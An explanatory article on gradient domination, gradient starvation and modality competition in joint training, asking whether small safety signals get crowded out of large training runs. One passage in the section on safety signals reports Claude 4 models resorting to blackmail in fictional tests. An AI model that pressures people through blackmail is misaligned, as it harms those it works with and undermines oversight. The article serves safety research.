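# Why weak training signals get crowded out in joint training, and what that means for safety objectives

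## How one training run learns from several signals at once

Developers often train a single neural network on several training signals in the same run. A training signal is any source of error or reward that changes the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A video model may learn from pictures and sound together. A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, learns from web pages, code and mathematics, and later from rewards for answers that are correct or harmless. Sometimes a strong signal crowds out a weaker one, meaning that it keeps the network from learning what it would have learned well from the weaker signal alone. This matters for AI safety because the data and rewards meant to make a model honest or harmless are often a small part of its training.

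### The joint update

Training needs a number for how wrong the network's output is, and that number is the loss. When a language model trains on ordinary text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that might come next. The loss on each token is

L = −log P(correct token | preceding text).

The loss is about 0.1 when the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 when it gives a probability of 0.01. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) writes the same objective with the opposite sign, as a likelihood that training maximises. The gradient of the loss has one entry per weight, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent repeatedly moves every weight a small step in the opposite direction to its entry. Computing the gradient over a whole dataset would take far too long, so each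 step averages the gradients from a batch, a sample of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand examples.

In joint training, one set of weights learns from several signals in the same run. The weights are shared, so a change that suits one signal also alters the network's output on all the others. Write θ for the weights, η for the learning rate (the size of the step) and gᵢ for the average gradient of signal i. The joint update is then

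θ ← θ − η (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ).

Each wᵢ combines the signal's share of the batch with any multiplier the developers apply. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) consider the case where every wᵢ is 1/n and point out that a few large gradients can determine nearly the whole average.

Suppose one source supplies 1% of the examples, and its gradients are a tenth as large as those from the other examples. Its term in the sum has a magnitude of 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, compared with 0.99 for the rest, so it makes up about 0.1% of the total magnitude.

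That figure alone doesn't determine whether the network will learn from the source. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a deliberately oversimplified problem. Each signal has its own parameter and a simple bowl-shaped loss, and gradient descent runs on the weighted sum of the losses. After t steps, the remaining distance to the optimum, as a fraction of the starting distance, is (1 − ηπ)ᵗ, where η is the learning rate and π is the signal's share. With a share of 0.001 and a learning rate of 1, 37% of the distance remains after 1,000 steps, but less than 1% remains after 5,000. The network learns the strong signal almost at once and the weak one much later, provided the run is long enough. Raising the learning rate doesn't solve this, because it first makes training unstable on the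 strong signal.

The optimiser matters too. Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent, divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, and in a simplified version of Adam the share π drops out of the toy problem. Kunstner and colleagues found something similar in the small version of GPT-2, where plain stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all of them. But this helps a weak signal only on weights that other signals largely leave alone. Where a strong signal acts on the same weight, Adam divides by the size of the combined gradient, so a signal that contributes 0.1% of the gradient still contributes only 0.1% of the update.

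Sharing also lets one signal undo another. For two signals, a small step changes the loss of the first by roughly

ΔL₁ ≈ −η (w₁‖g₁‖² + w₂ g₁·g₂).

The term w₁‖g₁‖² is the progress the signal makes by itself. The term w₂ g₁·g₂ is the side effect of the other signal, which helps when the angle between the two gradients is less than 90 degrees, does nothing at 90 degrees and harms above that. With the numbers from the example, the signal's own progress is 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.0001, and the side effect is 0.099 times the cosine of the angle. A cosine of −0.001, just over 90 degrees, therefore cancels almost all of the weak signal's progress, at least until the strong signal's loss falls and its gradient shrinks. The weak signal's small updates still accumulate in directions that no other signal affects.

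### The test for crowding out

A network can learn a signal badly even without competition from other signals, since fifty examples, for instance, may simply be too few. To check whether competition is the cause, one can train one copy of the model on the weak signal alone and another on the full mixture, with the same amount of the weak signal's data in each, and compare the two on the same ability. If the copy trained on the mixture does worse, the mixture crowded the signal out.

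Researchers in multi-task learning use a closely related term, negative transfer, which *Task Arithmetic in Trust Region* (2025) defines as joint training that performs worse than training on the tasks individually. The term's meaning has broadened, and *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models* (2025) lists uses that also cover a different problem, in which a model forgets old tasks when it learns new ones in sequence.

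*DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports a clean version of the test. The researchers trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters (another word for weights) once on 150 billion tokens of mathematics and once on the same amount of mathematics mixed with 400 billion tokens of code. Adding the code lowered accuracy from 20.5% to 17.6% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and from 13.1% to 12.1% on the harder MATH set. But when the model could write Python programs to solve the problems, adding the code raised accuracy from 11.4% to 19.7% on GSM8K and from 6.5% to 13.5% on MATH. The losses are small enough that chance could account for some of them, but chance is less likely to explain the gains. Either way, it is too coarse to say that the code crowded out the mathematics, because a claim of crowding out applies only to a particular ability measured in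 a particular way.

### Causes, and a different problem that resembles them

Several mechanisms can make the joint run perform worse. In gradient starvation, a feature the network has already learned removes the error that would have taught it another; *Gradient Starvation* (2020) formalises this for classifiers. In gradient domination, the summed update follows one signal because its gradients are much larger or more frequent. In gradient conflict, the signals' gradients point in opposed directions, so progress on one signal undoes progress on another. *Joint Modeling in Recommendations* (2025), a survey of recommender systems, names domination and conflict as the two main reasons for negative transfer through shared parameters. In capacity competition, the model is too small to fit everything, and its parameters go to the data that lowers the total loss most. The DeepSeek researchers conjecture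 that this explains their small model's lower mathematics scores. In reinforcement learning, a reward may also have no effect because the algorithm converts it into an update of zero.

Overwriting, unlike crowding out, happens when later training removes what earlier training taught, so the signals never compete within one run. *DeepSeekMath* also has an example of this. After training on 400 billion tokens of code, the small model solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval and 40.0% of those in MBPP, two programming tests. Training on a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics lowered those scores to 12.2% and 17.0%. The model from the mixed run scored 29.3% and 39.4%. Mixing the data therefore avoided the overwriting of code, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics without tools. A developer who confuses the two problems could easily apply the wrong remedy, since overwriting calls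 for a change in the order of training and crowding out calls for a change in the mixture.

### Rare, small, noisy and redundant signals

A signal can be weak because it is rare. If it appears in one of every 10,000 examples and each batch has 1,000 examples, it is absent from about nine batches in ten. Repeating the rare examples or giving them more weight compensates for this fairly directly, and Kunstner and colleagues found that giving rare classes more weight can improve plain gradient descent.

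A training signal can also be weak because its gradients are small, even if its examples are not rare. Wu and colleagues sampled several tasks with equal probability during reinforcement learning and still measured squared gradient sizes up to 33 times apart, or about 5.7 times apart before squaring. Large gradients did not mean fast learning. Of three mathematical tasks, simple arithmetic had the largest gradients but, after the first half of training, the smallest gains. The natural correction for differences in gradient size is to rescale the gradients, which balanced sampling does not do.

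Noise is harder to fix by raising a signal's weight, because a larger weight amplifies the noise too. In a noisy signal, the gradients of individual examples scatter widely around their average. Wu and colleagues write the expected squared size of a gradient measured on B examples as ‖g‖² + Tr(Σ)/B, where g is the true gradient and the second term comes from the scatter. For a source that supplies 1% of the batch, the second term is a hundred times larger than it would be if the source filled the batch. More independent examples per step, or many more steps, will average out the noise.

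A redundant signal may be frequent, large and noise-free at the start of training, but its gradient fades once the network can get those examples right in another way. Giving the signal more weight then has little effect, because it multiplies a gradient that is already close to zero. More data of the same kind also helps little, because the network already gets such examples right.

### The stages of training a language model

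Language models are trained in stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes pretraining the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and other general material, with next-token prediction as the only objective. Midtraining continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully selected data. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that "midtraining" has no standard definition, and uses it for any intermediate phase that is shorter than pretraining and longer than posttraining.

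Post-training turns the pretrained model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers, which teach it the form an answer should take. Preference tuning pushes it toward responses that a human judge, or a model of one, scores higher. Reinforcement learning lets the model attempt tasks and rewards the attempts that succeed. The order of these stages varies. The K2 team, for example, trained five specialist models with reinforcement learning, merged them, and only then fine-tuned the merged model on demonstrations, using 330 billion tokens.

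A safety signal is training data or reward meant to produce safe or honest behaviour, as opposed to skill at tasks. *Safety Mid-Training* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still apply most of it in post-training, though some have begun to add it earlier. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes the main forms used at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: synthetic documents that resemble pretraining text, such as stories about AI systems that behave well; chat transcripts that demonstrate good conduct; and reinforcement-learning environments that reward harmless behaviour. One effective set of transcripts, in which the model advises users on ethical dilemmas, contained only 3 million tokens.

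Some of these signals get a training stage to themselves. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* trained on 230,000 documents about AI behaviour, roughly 340 million tokens, with nothing else mixed in. Other signals can't crowd out a signal trained alone, but later stages may overwrite it. If the same documents were mixed into a midtraining stage the size of K2-Horizon's, they would make up about 0.02% of the tokens, and crowding out would become the concern. *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) used an actual mixture of this kind, mostly standard reinforcement-learning data with a small fraction of conversations that reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction.

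### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Reinforcement learning has no correct next token to compare against, only a score for the finished answer. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which the DeepSeek researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. The model produces a group of n answers with rewards r₁ to rₙ. The advantage of answer i is

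Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, rₙ)) / std(r₁, …, rₙ),

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how far the rewards spread. The update raises the probability of every token in an answer with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. The full method also limits how far the model can move.

If two of eight answers are correct, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one answer in 64 is correct (the group size in *DeepSeekMath*), its advantage is about 7.9. A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when it is rare in its group, whereas a source that is rare in a mixture has a weaker effect on training.

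When every answer in a group fails, each reward equals the group's mean, so *RePO* (2025) notes that the advantage is zero for the whole group. The same happens when every answer succeeds. *K2-Horizon* discards such groups. A behaviour that appears once in a thousand answers will be missing from about 94% of groups of 64, and the reward for it has no effect in those groups. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a model whose search queries were all malformed, so every attempt failed the format check and the reward stayed flat. A short round of supervised fine-tuning on a few hundred well-formed examples produced enough successes for the reward to have an effect.

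### The question about safety signals

A small training signal is not always crowded out. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a habit of mentioning goblins to a reward for one optional ChatGPT personality, which accounted for only 2.5% of responses. During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without that personality's instructions as in samples with them. The 2.5% measures customer use, not a share of training data, and OpenAI thinks that reusing model outputs as training examples can feed such a habit. Safety failures can also happen because relevant examples were missing from training, rather than crowded out by other data. When Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail in fictional tests, Kutasov and colleagues attributed this largely to gaps in the safety data, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats without tool use.

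When developers include safety signals in a large training run, does the model learn less from them than it would if trained on the same data alone, and if so, which of the causes is responsible?

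## Why a feature that already explains the answer stops others from being learned

A feature is any property of the input that helps predict the right answer. In a photograph of a dog, the shape of the ears is one feature and the lawn in the background may be another. Gradient starvation occurs when a network learns one feature and the remaining error is too small for it to learn another. This can happen even with a single dataset and a single objective.

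### How features share one error

Suppose that every example belongs to one of two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. A linear classifier multiplies each feature xⱼ by a weight wⱼ and adds the results to get a score, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, whose sign is its answer. The margin m is the score times y, so it is positive when the answer is right and grows with confidence. The classifier gives the right class a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The cross-entropy loss is again minus the logarithm of that probability:

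L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

Its gradient with respect to one weight is

∂L/∂wⱼ = −y xⱼ · 1/(1 + eᵐ).

The last factor is the probability that the classifier still assigns to the wrong class. This remaining error is 50% at a margin of 0 and 0.7% at a margin of 5. It multiplies the gradient of every feature in the example and depends only on the total margin, whichever feature produced it.

If two features have the values (3, 1) in every example of one class and (−3, −1) in every example of the other, either feature is enough to classify everything. Both weights start at zero, and the strong feature's weight stays 3 times the weak one's because its gradient is always 3 times as large. A feature's contribution to the margin is its weight times its size, so the contributions are in the ratio 9 to 1. At a joint margin of 5, the strong feature contributes 4.5 and the weak one 0.5. An input with only the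 weak feature gets a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−0.5)), or 62%. A classifier trained on the weak feature alone to the same margin would give it 99.3%.

That comparison favors the lone classifier, which takes ten times as many steps to reach a margin of 5. After as many steps as the joint run took, it would have a margin of about 2.6 and a confidence of 93%. So with equal data and equal training, adding the strong feature lowers the confidence based on the weak one by about 31 percentage points.

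Longer training barely helps. Ten times as many joint steps raise the total margin to 7.3 and the confidence on the weak feature to 68%. For the weak feature to contribute 5 to the margin, the total would have to reach 50. Since the error shrinks exponentially as the margin grows, that would take more than 10¹⁸ times as many steps as training on the weak feature alone. The weak feature stops being learned because the strong feature drives their shared error close to zero first. The weak feature's gradient is also three times smaller than the strong feature's throughout, but that alone would only slow its learning.

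Adam should narrow the gap in this example because each feature has its own weight and Adam updates both weights by similar amounts. The margin would then split 3 to 1, and the weak feature alone would get 78%.

### Why depth widens the gap

In a network with several layers, a feature reaches the output along a path, and its contribution is the product of the weights on that path. The gradient of each weight includes the other weights on the path as factors, so a path that already carries a lot grows faster. Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how fast, under strict assumptions about the data and the starting weights. In a network with N layers of weights, the contribution u of an input of size x grows at the rate

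du/dt = N · x^(2/N) · u^(2 − 2/N) · (remaining error).

This is x² times the error with one layer, as in the linear classifier, and 2xu times the error with two. With two layers, u therefore grows in proportion to its current value, at a rate that depends on the input's size.

Their formula describes one input, but it extends easily to two features that travel along separate paths and share only the error. In this example, both contributions start at 0.01 and the features have sizes 3 and 1, as before. When the joint margin reaches 5 in a two-layer network, the strong feature contributes 4.92 and the weak one 0.08. Confidence on the weak feature alone is then 52%, compared with 62% for the linear classifier. With three layers, the weak feature's contribution falls to about 0.05. As N rises, the exponent on x falls and the exponent on u rises, so in deeper networks a head start matters more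 and the size of the feature matters less.

All this depends on each feature having its own path. If both features feed the same hidden unit, every later weight scales them equally. Their input weights then grow in the ratio 3 to 1, and their contributions split 9 to 1, as they did without the extra layer.

### Rare features, dark cats and bright dogs

Tachet des Combes and colleagues coined the term gradient starvation in the same paper, and their main case concerns how often a feature appears. Every example of a class contains feature A, but only a fraction λ also contains feature B, and neither occurs in the other class. Examples without B teach the network only about A, and they reduce the error on the examples that contain both. A's weight therefore grows at least 1/λ times as fast as B's. If training stops once the network is at least 1 − δ confident on every example of the class, its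 confidence on an input with B alone is at most

1 / (1 + (δ/(1 − δ))^λ).

Suppose training continues to 99.99% confidence. If B appears in a tenth of the examples, the ceiling on confidence is 72%, and if it appears in a hundredth, the ceiling is 52%. The researchers conclude that the network can't classify such inputs. That is a bit strong, since 52% confidence still gives the correct answer, though very little contrary evidence would change it. A feature that appears in half the examples can still reach 99%, so the bound matters only for fairly rare features.

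One experiment darkened 12,500 photographs of cats by compressing their pixel values into the range 0 to 127, and brightened 12,500 photographs of dogs by compressing theirs into 128 to 255. A standard image network trained on these pictures classified other darkened cats and brightened dogs with 100% accuracy. On unmodified photographs it scored 43.2%, worse than guessing. The network was trained with Adam, whose rescaling did not prevent the failure.

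The test shows that the network's answers depended on brightness. The researchers took this as proof that brightness had kept the network from ever learning whiskers, outlines and the other features. The test doesn't prove that, because some of the network's internal units might still have responded to whiskers without affecting the answer.

### When a strong feature starves a weak one

*Gradient Starvation*, the 2020 follow-up, begins with a smaller example, in which a two-layer network with 500 hidden units classifies points that form two crescents in a plane, one per class. When the crescents interlock slightly, no straight line separates them, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. When they are moved slightly apart, a nearly vertical line fits through the narrow gap between them. The network then reaches almost zero loss using only the horizontal coordinate,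 even though its boundary runs very close to many of the points. Longer training didn't change this, and neither did the Adam optimiser, a different architecture or any of several standard regularisers (methods meant to stop a network from fitting its training data too closely).

The theory in the paper defines starvation by where training ends. Let s₁ be the strength of feature 1 in the data and z₂ the trained network's response to feature 2. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

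dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0,

that is, if strengthening the first feature lowers the final response to the second. The researchers prove that this happens when feature 1 is the stronger and the two features overlap in the same examples. The proof covers two classes, two features and a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its weights. It also assumes weight decay, a penalty on large weights that gives training a definite end point. Under these conditions starvation is permanent, since the weak feature ends up with a smaller response however long training lasts.

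If every example contains only one feature, the features' equations separate and no feature starves another. So a large body of code can't use up the error on a separate set of safety examples unless something the network learns from the code also predicts the answers there. Starvation is more likely within the safety data. If every harmful request contains an alarming word such as "bomb", that word explains all the refusals, and little error is left to train the model to recognize what makes a request harmful. Pictures and sound in the same video can compete in the same way.

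The remedy in the paper, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

L = Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢŷᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σ ŷᵢ²,

where ŷᵢ is the raw score for example i and λ now sets the strength of the penalty. Ordinary training can always lower the loss a little by becoming more confident in a feature the network already uses. The penalty makes that costly and pulls every example toward the same moderate margin. Where the strong feature is faint or misleading, the network needs another feature to get there.

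| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs with adversarial noise | 30.1% | 67.7% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs with adversarial noise | 14.3% | 24.9% |
| Coloured digits with the colour cue reversed | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| Hair colour in CelebA portraits, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

In the first two tests, the researchers altered each picture slightly in the way most likely to cause a mistake. Accuracy on unaltered pictures stayed the same or rose a little. In the third, the network had to tell low digits from high ones, and the colour of the digit agreed with the label in 80% or 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A network trained on grey digits scored 73.0%, so spectral decoupling recovered most of the achievable accuracy. It did not remove the colour feature. Given colour with no digit, both networks made the same mistakes,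 but the one trained with spectral decoupling was much less confident, so the shape could outweigh the colour when a digit was present. In the CelebA test, blond men made up only 0.85% of the training portraits. Spectral decoupling raised accuracy for the worst group but lowered average accuracy by about three points.

These gains depended on knowing what to look for. For the coloured digits, the researchers used access to the test conditions to choose the settings, and they describe the result as only a probe of what the method can do. For CelebA, they used a variant with four separate settings and tuned it for performance on the worst group.

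Spectral decoupling would not change the 9 to 1 split in the example with sizes 3 and 1. Every training example there contains the two features in the same proportion, so any loss that depends only on the output changes the two weights in the ratio 3 to 1. The penalty would hold the margin down, but it could change the split only if the strong feature were weaker than usual in some training examples.

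### Unlearned features and unused ones

Starvation is one explanation for a broader tendency called simplicity bias, in which networks rely on simple features and ignore complex ones that predict the answer as well or better. The network learns a simple feature early, which leaves little error to drive learning of the others. A network that ignores a feature may never have built an internal representation of it, or may have built one that its last layer gives little weight. Accuracy on the final answer doesn't distinguish these cases.

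Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested this on Waterbirds, a set of composite pictures in which water birds mostly appear over water and land birds over land. They trained a network on pictures whose backgrounds always matched the bird. When the bird and background didn't match, its accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%. On the same kinds of birds against plain grey, it was 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but its predictions relied more on the background when the two conflicted.

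Their remedy is to replace the last layer with one trained on a small dataset in which the misleading cue doesn't predict the answer. This raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on the standard Waterbirds data and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA hair colour. The CelebA result suggests that much of what looked like a failure to learn features in that dataset was a failure to use them. However, these networks had already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and may have learned the relevant bird and hair features there.

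A second experiment used networks without that earlier training. Each picture had a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and something harder in its bottom half: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The design follows an earlier study by Shah and colleagues, who found that networks trained on such pictures rely entirely on the simple half. Kirichenko and colleagues found the same when the two halves always agreed in training, with 0% accuracy on the worst group. A linear classifier trained on the network's internal activations could still identify the harder digits and the clothes with high accuracy, but it had much more trouble with cars and trucks. When the simple half was wrong in 1% of training pictures, the classifier could recover all three kinds of harder feature almost as well as from a network trained on them alone. This fits the mechanism, because those exceptions keep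 producing error that the simple feature can't remove.

A network can also fail to learn a feature at all. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained small networks on 32-bit strings. The first half of each string held an easy feature that a single linear layer could extract, and the second half a hard one that required combining bits nonlinearly. The hard feature predicted the label 90% of the time, but the networks relied on the easy one even when it was right only 80% of the time. Linear classifiers could then no longer read the hard feature from the last hidden layer, and nonlinear ones did little better. Classifiers could still read single bits from the second half with about 80% accuracy, so the raw information had survived, but the network had not learned to combine it.

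In their image experiments, when colour and shape predicted the label equally well, the researchers could read less information about shape from the trained network's activations than from those of a network with random weights. The trained networks relied more on colour than on shape, and more on shape than on texture. These features ranked in the same order by how easily they could be read from an untrained network, so one can get some idea before training of which feature a network will rely on. Because some features can be read before training, finding one in a trained network doesn't prove that training put it there, and a comparison with an untrained network is necessary.

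Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) found in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard a useful feature before the last layer. They also found that retraining a classifier on features from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

If the network has learned a feature but doesn't use it, training a new last layer on a small balanced dataset may be enough to fix the problem. A feature the network never learned requires further training of the whole network on examples where the easy feature gives the wrong answer, perhaps with extra weight on those examples.

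### Evidence from language models

The evidence for large language models is much thinner, and papers use the term "gradient starvation" for different things. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) uses it for groups of answers that all get the same reward and so produce no update. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) uses it for frequent, easy tokens that outweigh rare ones, which is closer to gradient domination.

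Zhao and Du (2026) studied this most directly in *Syntax vs. Semantics*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on simple artificial programs. The model had to learn both the code's punctuation and variable binding, meaning which earlier value a variable name refers to. The gradients on variable names stayed small early in training, even though the model was still getting those names wrong, and rose sharply later. When Zhao and Du blocked the gradients from punctuation and other syntax tokens, the model learned binding sooner. It also left the early plateau sooner when they removed those tokens from the data.

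This is good causal evidence that syntax delays binding, at least in a small model. It is weaker evidence for starvation in the sense used here, because predicting a semicolon correctly doesn't remove the error on a variable name. Zhao and Du propose two other ways syntax could delay binding. The first is that gradients from syntax are larger and dominate the update. They also suggest that attention, the mechanism by which the model draws on earlier tokens, settles on punctuation, which leaves the relevant variable with almost no attention and hence almost no gradient. The effect was temporary. In Pythia-160M, a real language model with 160 million parameters, the updates began to align steadily with variable binding after about 20,000 training steps. Zhao and Du had no version of Pythia trained without syntax to compare it with, so that result is consistent with their account but doesn't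 test it.

Two theoretical papers come closer to the original mechanism. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) considers a transformer whose later layers memorise the training examples before its attention learns the underlying rule. The gradient that would train attention to learn the rule has an upper bound proportional to the square root of the loss. If memorisation cuts the loss by a factor of 100 and nothing else changes, the bound falls by a factor of 10.

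*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) examines a model that can answer a query from a memorised pairing or, which is harder to learn, by finding the pairing in its prompt. Once the model has memorised the common pairings, examples that follow them give almost no gradient toward reading the prompt. Rare queries still provide that gradient, as do common queries whose usual partner has been swapped for another. If 20% of queries are rare and 10% of the common ones have a swapped partner, 28% of the data continues to teach the model to read its prompt. These examples keep the error from vanishing, as the 1% of exceptions do in the two-part pictures.

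Safety training shows a related effect across the tokens of a single answer. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue that even before safety training, a model can predict the rest of a refusal once it has begun, so the later tokens give little gradient and training mainly changes the first few. The effect is probably partial, since the two Llama models they measured gave the later tokens an average probability of only around 0.5. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds that gradients concentrate on early tokens, but attributes this to each token's dependence on those before it. In preference tuning, *ConfPO* (2025) reports that training only on tokens the model was unsure of worked better than training on all of them, while training only on the confident ones either didn't help or made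 results worse.

Developers can also use this principle deliberately. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. With ordinary fine-tuning, the model picked up both habits. When every training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered in English after the instruction was removed, though it still often used capitals. Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training has less reason to change the model's general behaviour. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), a separate paper with the same main title, adds that the more strongly an instruction brings out an unwanted behaviour before training, the less of that behaviour remains afterwards.

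This is the clearest demonstration in a large commercial model that a habit can be kept from being learned when something else already explains the answer. But here the explanation came from the prompt, whereas in gradient starvation it comes from another feature the network has learned. The model may also simply have learned to speak Spanish when told to. Tan and colleagues leave a full account of the mechanism to future work.

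None of these studies includes a direct test on a large language model. Such a test would train two copies of a model on the same safety examples, one with an easy cue, such as the word "bomb", in every harmful request and the other with the cue removed. It would then compare how often each copy complies with harmful requests that lack the word. If the copy trained with the cue complied more often, its internal activations could show whether it had failed to learn what makes a request harmful or had learned it but wasn't using it.

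## Competition between modalities in one network

A modality is a kind of input, such as images, sound or text. When a network receives two modalities for each example, both help it predict the same label and so share one error, which is the condition for gradient starvation. Wang, Tran and Feiszli (2019), in *What Makes Training Multi-modal Classification Networks Hard?*, found that adding a second modality often lowers accuracy, even though the extra information should raise it or, at worst, leave it unchanged.

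### When a second input makes a network worse

The main dataset was Kinetics, which has 260,000 videos of 400 kinds of human action. One of the inputs was optical flow, which records how each part of the picture moves from frame to frame.

| Inputs | Joint network | Best single-input network |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures and sound | 71.4% | 72.6% (pictures) |
| Pictures and optical flow | 71.3% | 72.6% (pictures) |
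| Sound and optical flow | 58.3% | 62.1% (flow) |
| All three | 70.0% | 72.6% (pictures) |

The joint networks used late fusion, in which each modality passes through its own encoder (a stack of layers) and a small classifier combines the results. Such a network could match the picture network exactly by ignoring the sound, but training doesn't find that solution.

Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting. The joint network, which used pictures and sound, made fewer mistakes than the picture network on its training videos but more on new ones. It has nearly twice as many weights, and it overfits to sound much faster than to pictures. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised its accuracy only to 72.9%. When trained with the Adam optimizer, the joint network still scored lower than the picture network, at 66.4% compared with 69.3%.

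Their remedy, Gradient-Blending, starts from a measure of how useful each modality's training is. Let O be the gap between the loss on new videos and the loss on training videos, and let G be the amount by which training has lowered the loss on new videos. The ratio |ΔO/ΔG| is then the amount of memorisation that comes with each unit of real progress. The network gets three losses, one from a classifier on the pictures, one from a classifier on the sound and one from the joint classifier. Short trial runs measure O and G for each, and the weight of each loss is

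wᵢ ∝ Gᵢ / Oᵢ².

For pictures and sound, the weights were 0.63 for pictures, 0.014 for sound and 0.356 for the joint classifier. Accuracy rose to 74.7%, or 75.8% when the researchers recalculated the weights every few passes through the data. Equal weights gave only 70.8%, so the extra losses alone don't explain the gain. Accuracy improved most for actions with a distinctive sound, such as clapping and laughing.

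Oddly, the network made better use of sound when the sound's own loss had almost no weight. This suggests that the pictures weren't simply crowding out the sound. The sound, which was easy to memorise and scored only 19.7% alone, may have been interfering with the pictures. The whole network's accuracy can't settle this, because it doesn't show which encoder learned less.

A more controlled experiment supports the same conclusion. Burenko and Vetrov (2026), in *Fusion-Free Multimodal Classification with Heterogeneous Deep Ensembles*, made two artificial modalities from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each example paired two different photographs of the same class, one from 95% of the training set and the other from the remaining 5%. The training set has 50,000 photographs, so the network saw each photograph in the small set about 19 times in every pass through the large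 one. The joint network scored 34.0%, while two networks trained only on the large set, with their outputs averaged, scored 78.5%.

When the two sets were equal in size, the joint network scored 82.5%, compared with 71.6% for a pair of networks trained on one set. A second modality can help a lot when the two are balanced. Burenko and Vetrov argue that in the unbalanced case, the network learns the weak modality quickly and never fully learns the slower, stronger one. Wang and colleagues found that joint training also helped on a subset of AudioSet, a collection of videos labelled by their sounds. The joint network had an average precision of 36.5, compared with 29.1 for sound alone and 22.1 for pictures alone.

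### How a random head start decides the winner

Huang, Lin and colleagues proved in *Modality Competition* (2022) that joint training can leave an informative modality unlearned. In their model of the data, each of K classes has one pattern in each modality, and the patterns don't overlap. An example contains the pattern for its own class, a few weaker patterns from other classes, and noise. For a given modality, a small fraction μ of examples contain the right pattern too faintly to identify the class.

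The network has a separate group of neurons for each class in each modality. The score for class j is the sum of their outputs,

fⱼ = Σ σ(w·x¹) + Σ σ(v·x²),

where x¹ and x² are the two inputs, w and v are the weights of individual neurons, and σ is the activation function. Training changes only w and v. The function σ is zero for negative values, proportional to a power x^q with q of at least 3 for small positive values, and a straight line beyond that. A neuron that responds weakly therefore has a very small gradient.

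The weights start as small random numbers, and by chance some neurons already respond slightly to the pattern they need to learn. Write Γ for the best such match in one modality's group of neurons. Early in training, each step changes it by approximately

Γ ← Γ + ηAΓ^(q−1),

where η is the learning rate and A is roughly constant. Suppose that q is 3, A is the same for both modalities, and one starts with a match of 0.0011 and the other with 0.0010. When the first reaches 1, the second has reached only about 0.011. A 10% head start has become a lead of about 90 to 1.

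Which modality wins also depends on the data. The winner is the one with the larger Γ₀ · d^(1/(q−2)), where Γ₀ is the starting match and d measures the strength of the class's pattern in the training data. The modality with the stronger pattern usually wins, but Huang and colleagues prove that the weaker one still has a chance even when the difference in strength is extreme.

In the second phase, the winning modality's neurons reach the linear part of σ and the loss starts to fall quickly. The losing modality's neurons stay near their starting values until training has almost converged, when little error remains to train them. The modalities compete separately for each class, so one network can learn to recognise some classes by their pictures and others by their sound.

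A network trained on one modality reaches zero training error, and its test error is about μ, the share of examples in which that modality is too faint. The joint network also reaches zero training error, but its test error is about

p₁μ₁ + p₂μ₂,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of classes that each modality wins. If pictures are too faint in 5% of examples and sound in 20%, and pictures win 80% of the classes, the joint network fails on 8% of new examples. The picture network fails on 5%. A network that learned both properly would fail only when both were too faint, or on 1% of examples if the two problems are independent.

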